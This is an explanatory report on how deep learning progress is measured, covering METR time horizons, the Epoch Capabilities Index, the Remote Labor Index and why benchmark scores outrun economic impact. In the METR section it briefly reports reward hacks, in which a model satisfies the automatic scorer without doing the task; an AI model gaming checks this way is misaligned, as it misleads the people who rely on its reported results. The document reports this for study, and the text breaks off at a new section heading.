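# Rapid AI progress and limited usefulness: how to judge where deep learning stands

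## Why strong test results and modest usefulness need explaining

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data, so they learn their abilities from examples and programmers don't have to code those abilities by hand. It is the method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most of what people now mean by AI. Deep learning systems' scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming have risen quickly, but for years these systems did very little of the ordinary paid work in the economy. Researchers disagree about why this gap exists and how long it will last.

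In 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. In two years, he said, the field had gone from ChatGPT to models that could reason and that wrote better code than he did, even though he had studied software engineering in college. Erdil had just said that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. Both had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work and in which Patel is an investor.

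Erdil answered that there is no trend line to full automation that one could simply extend. People who extend the curves of AI progress predict it for 2027 or 2030, but the automated share of the economy was so low in 2025 that extending that curve gives a wait of centuries. Erdil believed neither forecast. He preferred to count the large abilities that AI systems still lacked and ask how long the earlier ones had taken to arrive. This method is sensible, but the answer depends heavily on how one counts the abilities.

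Ilya Sutskever, who has built such systems himself, sees the same puzzle. He co-founded OpenAI and co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview of November 2025, Patel remarked that the models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed, saying that the models do well on hard tests, yet "the economic impact seems to be dramatically behind". He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The fix introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, the model agrees and brings back the first. Sutskever suspected that the models are trained too narrowly and generalise poorly, meaning that they are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations. He still expected strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy.

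### The basic terms

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them slightly after each error. A network trained on enough labelled photographs of cats and dogs will learn to tell the two apart without anyone describing their features to it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each word or word fragment of training text, so a toy model with a thousand weights trained on a million words needs about six billion operations. Real training runs are so much larger that researchers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Besiroglu put the growth in training compute from AlexNet to the largest models of 2025 at nine or ten orders of magnitude, a factor of one billion to ten billion.

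A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, consists of exam-style questions at undergraduate level. Newer benchmarks are closer to office work. One task in a benchmark by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis is to calculate, from expenditure reports, what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI claims that its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of that benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Counting every question with at least one correct attempt would have given the same score or a higher one.

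A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two and answer 408.

Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In the simple version Sutskever described to Patel, the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or "thoughts" before it produces a solution, and the solution's score is the training signal for every step. If a program written to sort a list passes its checks, for example, all the steps that led to it become a little more likely next time. With this method, the model learns nothing until it finishes an attempt, so learning from long tasks is slow. Value functions estimate partway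 through whether things are going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell the move was bad before the game ends. Sutskever expects developers to use them more.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. To book a flight, for example, an agent has to search, compare fares, fill in the passenger's details and pay. When Erdil spoke to Patel, he thought the systems available at the time could not do even this properly, though he expected them to manage it by the end of that year.

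A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report by 新智元, describes a two-agent scaffold that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, used in 2026. One agent does the project, and the other reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots, checking them line by line against the brief and sending the work back. This repeats until the reviewer has no more complaints or the budget runs out. A test score obtained this way therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold.

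Finally, a drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could take over any job done at a computer without anyone redesigning the job for it. If a bookkeeper who works from home left her company, for example, the system would get her logins and inbox, work out which invoices were in dispute and whom to ask about them, and continue her work. Besiroglu pointed out that the predicted arrival date depends on whether the system must do everything that people do remotely or only most of it, so forecasts that use the phrase don't always refer to the same thing.

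### Ability under test, ability at work, and actual use

Discussions of how useful AI is tend to run three questions together:

1. What can a system do under test?
2. What can it do in a real workplace?
3. How much do people in fact use it?

A good answer to any one of these questions leaves the other two open. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts blindly compared the work of models with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to the professionals in nearly all sectors. But the models did best when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. They did less well in occupations that depend on relationships built up over time, or on guessing what a client really wants. The near-parity was real, but GDPval showed it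 only under the test's conditions.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call the mismatch between scores and economic impact a "productivity paradox" and attribute it partly to the benchmarks. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. To test the models on more realistic work, Hong and colleagues collected tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models by the standard they expect of a human colleague. The two leading models scored 65% on average.

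In November 2026 Epoch tried again with newer models. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5.2 and claimed in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the underlying model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. That same month Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models she tested, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation applying its own standard, and its tasks are still a test, although they come from a workplace. But users have had similar complaints. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted.

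Use has to be measured separately from test performance. Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026) drew on anonymised transcripts of conversations with Claude from November 2025. Claude itself answered set questions about each conversation: how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave the model, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or private life. This method covers a great many conversations, but it relies on a model's judgement of its own success. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026 and produced with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

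AI can also be heavily used without being very useful. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, cites a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. Forty percent said that in the past month they had received "workslop", low-quality AI-made work that they or a colleague then had to redo. People's recollections are imprecise, but every one of those cases would count as adoption in a tally of users or conversations.

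### Three candidate explanations

One possible explanation is that AI systems still lack important abilities. Besiroglu listed the broad abilities they had gained over the previous ten years, roughly one every three years. They first learned to play complex games, then to use language fluently, then to reason abstractly, along with coding and perhaps mathematics. He said the abilities that remain might include staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as fully as a person does. Sutskever's suspicion about generalisation also fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, systems should fail at real work even when they have the files, the tools and plenty of time.

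Patel put forward a more hopeful view, which he credited to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, that the models already have the core of general intelligence but are held back by thin context and a lack of the right training data. Patel noted that turning a raw language model into a competent chatbot took only about 1% more compute, and suggested that turning one into a competent agent might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go, and that training it on text would not have worked. He argued that an ability looks easy to add in hindsight because people forget the years of other work it depends on.

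The structure of jobs may also help explain the gap. Erdil's example was travel agents, who spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, though outsiders think of that as the job. Software that books perfectly would therefore not replace them and would barely affect the economy. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, similarly writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on work benchmarks to go along with real utility, but they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. If this explanation is right, AI should take over one task after another while most jobs survive in altered form.

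The remaining possible explanation is slow diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention, and it takes time because firms have to change much else before they benefit. Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which involved more mechanical power but also changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities. Price can also slow adoption. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in the industry newsletter *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. If diffusion is the main obstacle, AI should keep getting more useful for years even if nobody trains a better model.

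All three explanations may be true at once, and they are hard to separate. When Patel objected that the rest of computer work consists of tasks like booking a flight, Erdil answered that one might as well say that everything a person does consists of moving parts of the body. The difficulty lies in putting the pieces together. A point about jobs had become one about a missing ability. The explanations still have different implications for the future. Missing abilities could hold AI back for decades or arrive with the next advance in training, whereas firms tend to reorganise gradually regardless of progress in the laboratories.

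### How far the premise still holds

Patel's question and Sutskever's remark both date from 2025, and the gap they describe has narrowed since. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects in which human experts judge whether a client would accept the AI's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The best figure on the leaderboard of 10 November 2026 was 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The projects involve no client conversations or months-long assignments, so this does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

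The change affects some of the candidate explanations more than others. Slow diffusion cannot explain the 2.5%, because no firm had to adopt anything. The agents had the brief and the files, and their work fell short. Missing abilities were the natural explanation for most of those failures, and thirteen months later there are far fewer failures of that kind. The remaining ones may also differ in character. Sutskever's example of the programmer with two alternating bugs describes the systems of 2025. Mollick, writing about Fable 5.2 in November 2026, still found areas where it fell well behind human experts, but simple errors and hallucinations (invented facts) were no longer the reason, and he found the new weaknesses harder to describe.

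## How AI capability is measured and what the scores leave out

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a system solved. These percentages rank systems on one test, but 60% on an exam is not comparable to 60% on a set of programming problems, and an employer can't estimate from either figure how much work a system could take over. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

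### Measuring tasks in human time

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times how quickly they can finish each task. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

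The original suite had 170 tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* breaks them down into 66 single-step tasks of one to thirty seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST that mostly take between a minute and five hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of at least eight hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

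METR's staff then choose a scaffold for the model using a small practice set, and run the model six independent times on every task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may produce. The staff also look for reward hacks, in which the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. In simplified notation:

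p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln T − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the chance is one half, so T is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, T / 4^(1/b). A hypothetical AI model with T = 2 hours and b = 1 succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

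The two hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

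### The series since GPT-4

The table uses rounded values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the Claude Opus 4.5 figure from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
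| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These values depend on the task suite and on how METR fits the results. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and later rose to three hours, although the model hadn't changed.

The doubling time depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. With the enlarged suite, METR got 196 days for the whole period, close to the earlier estimate, but only 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 44 hours a year later at the slower rate and more than 200 hours at the faster one. The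 faster rate depends more on the newest models, which METR can measure least well.

METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human needs for it, a model can complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length it is estimating, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

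Noise of this kind can hide fast progress as well as exaggerate it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She didn't take that estimate literally, but still decided her forecast had been much too conservative.

By February 2026 METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For later models, some people have converted other scores into horizons. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. He was extrapolating from a different scale, and no one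 had timed people on enough tasks of that length to check his estimate.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR had examined the acceleration of that research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

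Adding longer tasks raises the limit of what METR can measure, but each one is expensive. Timing one professional on a month-long task costs a month's pay, and calculating a geometric mean requires timing several. If the horizon really doubles every few months, models will reach the new limit while METR is still collecting human times for the next set of tasks.

### What a 50% horizon means for reliability

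Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when the Mythos result caused alarm online. He pointed out that models still had plenty of room to improve on METR's suite if the standard was 80% or 95% success. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI.

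A simple model shows how much the standard matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional T hours, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t/T), so t = T × log₂(1/p)

With T = 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about 5 hours (16 × 0.322) and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours). The chance of finishing a 40-hour task is about 18%.

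The 80% figure reported for Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the predicted 5 hours. The model above predicts 87% success on tasks of that length, so the agent fails about one time in five rather than the predicted one in eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the figure at about 4 hours, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the true gap could be wider.

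Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger shortfall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

Data from real work show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If failures came at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21% rather than 35%.

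Agents do worse on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and better on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for an AI system. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A small change to the model reproduces the Mythos figure. Suppose the agent can't do one task in ten, however short, and the constant-rate rule holds for the other nine. If the 50% horizon is still 16 hours, the 80% horizon drops to about 3 hours 12 minutes. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would fit too, so this doesn't prove that one task in ten is impossible for Mythos Preview. But under this version, the agent wouldn't reach 99% success at any task length. An employer who gives an agent only short tasks may therefore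 get much less reliability than the 14-minute figure implies.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and mistakes in the tasks would strongly affect the result. If two tasks in a hundred are broken, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, which are very similar to each other. That is a reasonable guess about the speed of improvement, but it doesn't establish how long a task one could safely hand over today, so Marcus's objection still holds on that point.

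### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon comes from one organisation's suite of mostly software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, pools the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Averaging the percentages wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests and a point on an easy test means less than a point on a hard one. Epoch instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together, using a method that psychologists developed for exams:

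expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's software estimates these values by finding the best fit to all known results at once. If one model took tests X and Y and another took Y and Z, their scores on Y make it possible to compare X with Z. Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

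GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 in Epoch's tables, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch later estimated the rate at 14 points a year, using data up to September 2026.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. This is close to the pace METR has recently measured, but the two measures aren't independent, because developers concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and gains there raise both numbers. The index also helps guard against reading too much into one result. In May 2026 Marcus pointed to a graph on which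 Mythos Preview was not far off the existing ECI trend, although many people had seen its time horizon as a break with the past.

An index like this needs a steady supply of harder tests, and these don't stay hard for long. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, at the level of professional research. At its release in July 2025 it had 50 problems, and the best system solved about 5%. Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 (97.6%) and also solved the last problem that no AI system had managed, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated. The starting and final scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections on that scale could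 not explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months.

### What the test tasks leave out

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Witkin quotes further differences from METR's paper: no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. In an office, one task depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. A test that gives an agent a broken program and a checker for the repaired version doesn't measure how well the agent handles these conditions.

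The human times are similarly biased. METR's professionals don't know the project when they start a task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who has maintained the software for years might need much less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His case is strong for the level of ability. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. But a constant bias would shift the whole curve without changing the doubling time, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels. Scores on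 clean tasks could therefore overstate what agents can do and still give a fair idea of how fast they improve.

Naam disputes that too, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the real tasks AI completes with 80% success are 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. The horizon he derives from ECI scores is roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap was to be expected, because people who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, but even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a threefold gap.

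Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. In OpenAI's data, its agents got better at hard tasks faster than they became dependable on easy ones. In March 2026 they completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Results also varied by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models to users.

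METR's November suite partly tests judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Two tasks are a small sample, and the evaluators were METR's own employees. But a suite with only automatic scoring could not have detected these failures.

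Flaws in the tests can distort scores even on the narrow abilities they cover. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training, though Witkin notes that it's unclear how many of those tasks METR used for its graph. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a fault and must write a fix, which automatic tests accept or reject. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

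OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This inflates scores, and there's no reason to expect that to cancel out the effect of faulty tests, which lower them. High scores are also suspect, because an agent that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that would reject an equally good fix of its own. OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September.

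Even if every test item were corrected, it would still matter which kinds of work the tests include. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They used a language model to match about 10,000 of the tasks to fields of work and to skills, then checked a sample of 90 by hand and found roughly 90% agreement.

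The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Management work made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The range of skills was just as narrow. Most tasks involved getting information or working with computers, and very few involved dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

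Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark designers' preference for fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check. They concede that programming ability can speed up work in many other fields, so the 7.6% understates how much of the economy software skills can affect. But writing a program to search contracts doesn't show that an agent can advise a client on which contract to sign.

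They also criticise human completion time as a measure of difficulty, because it depends on the person as well as the task. They instead count the distinct steps in a task and define an agent's autonomy as the largest number of steps at which its success rate still meets a chosen threshold. However, the count leaves out how the steps depend on one another and what happens when circumstances change partway through. Success fell sharply by this measure too as tasks grew more complex, even in software engineering, the field with the most benchmarks. Agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others even on simple tasks.

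## Tests that use real paid work

Researchers write most benchmark tasks for the test, which is one reason the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) instead consists mainly of projects clients had already bought from freelancers. Each project comes with a brief, the files the freelancer needed and the finished work, so people can compare an AI agent's attempt with work that had a real price.

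### Building the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index together. Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers who replied, paying about $41 per sample. These freelancers had each worked 2,341 hours on the platform on average. Roughly 85% of the projects came from their samples. For most of the rest, the researchers found digital work online and asked its makers for permission to use it, and for the hours it took and its price. After cleaning and filtering, they kept 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture.

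The projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. The median project took only 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages, with the largest running to 450 hours and $22,500. The freelancers reported their own hours, which may be inaccurate. However, longer projects tended to cost more, and the average time matches that of 275 other Upwork jobs the researchers sampled.

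The researchers excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose quality only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those exclusions probably make the index easier than the freelance market. But they also excluded content writing and related categories, because AI systems could already do many of those projects. The first scores would have been higher if the index had included ordinary copywriting.

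### One project from brief to verdict

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The freelancer received a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications, and had to produce a 3D model and photorealistic images of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

An AI agent gets the same brief and files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes a set-up in which the agent works on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D design. The agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see the result. It has up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticises its drafts.

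Human evaluators then compare the agent's ring with the freelancer's. They give it a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a 3 if it is better. They don't penalise a flaw that the freelancer's version shares. Three people judge each project independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3.

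Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had. But a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client wouldn't accept the ring as finished work. The project counts as a failure, with no credit for the parts that Fable 5 got right.

In the 2025 tests, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more informative. They reviewed every piece of AI work the evaluators had passed, and in a random sample of 50 projects they found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, because there would be fewer obvious failures and more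 close calls.

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

The first three scores in this table come from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last comes from Welingelichte Kringen's report on the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same figure.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
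| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports, including The Decoder's, give the July result as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project in 240. In November, the runners-up were Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (17.1%).

With so few projects, chance has a noticeable effect on the scores. The usual 95% margin for a share p of n projects is

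1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 41.3% on 240 projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a different sample of similar projects might have given anything from 35% to 47%. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is too large to be luck. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, which is no real difference. The rise from six projects in October to ten in February could also have been luck.

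The tests also changed between rounds. In 2025, Scale AI's computer-use agents had one hour per project by default, and an average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026, agents had 24 hours, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. But better conditions alone don't seem to have been enough. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 4% of the projects, even though the researchers had already installed more software and greatly extended the time limit.

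Comparisons between models tested in the same round are safer. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% in similar scaffolds, though Fable 5 had three times the budget. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1. Unless Fable 5.2 had a far better set-up, most of that gap must come from the model.

Some of the jump may be specific to the kind of work in the index. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animations and videos with sound, which make up much of the RLI. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work graded against a list of criteria, the score rose only from 61.5% for Fable 5.1 to 66.1% for Fable 5.2, while the automation rate on the RLI more than doubled.

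All-or-nothing grading can also turn modest improvements into large jumps. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability q, so it completes the whole project with probability q¹⁰. If q is 69%, the agent completes about 2.4% of such projects; if q is 91.5%, it completes about 41%. Real projects aren't this uniform, but the example shows that accepted work, which is still what matters to a client, can rise sixteenfold without a sixteenfold rise in skill.

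The Center for AI Safety has said that the score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. This fits the first and last scores, which are about four doublings and thirteen months apart. But the estimate relies heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score in November would have been 21.3%, and the doubling time about four months.

The automation rate also can't keep doubling, because two more doublings from 41.3% would exceed 100%. Its odds, p/(1 − p), have no upper limit. They rose from 0.026 to 0.70 over the thirteen months, doubling about every 2.7 months. If that continued, the automation rate would be about 76% after six months and 95% after thirteen. But the remaining projects are the ones the best model has failed so far, and they may be harder than the trend implies.

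The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $20,000 design job. In 2025, the projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2% by value rather than 2.5%. To measure possible savings, Mazeika and colleagues defined "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

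Suppose a client has one project worth $200 and another worth $600, and an agent completes only the cheaper one, for $10. The total cost falls from $800 to $610, so autoflation is about 24%. This figure leaves out what the client spends on the agent's failed attempt at the other project and on finding out that it failed.

A low cost per attempt can still mean a high cost per accepted project. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project in July, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most projects would finish within it.

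### The projects that still fail

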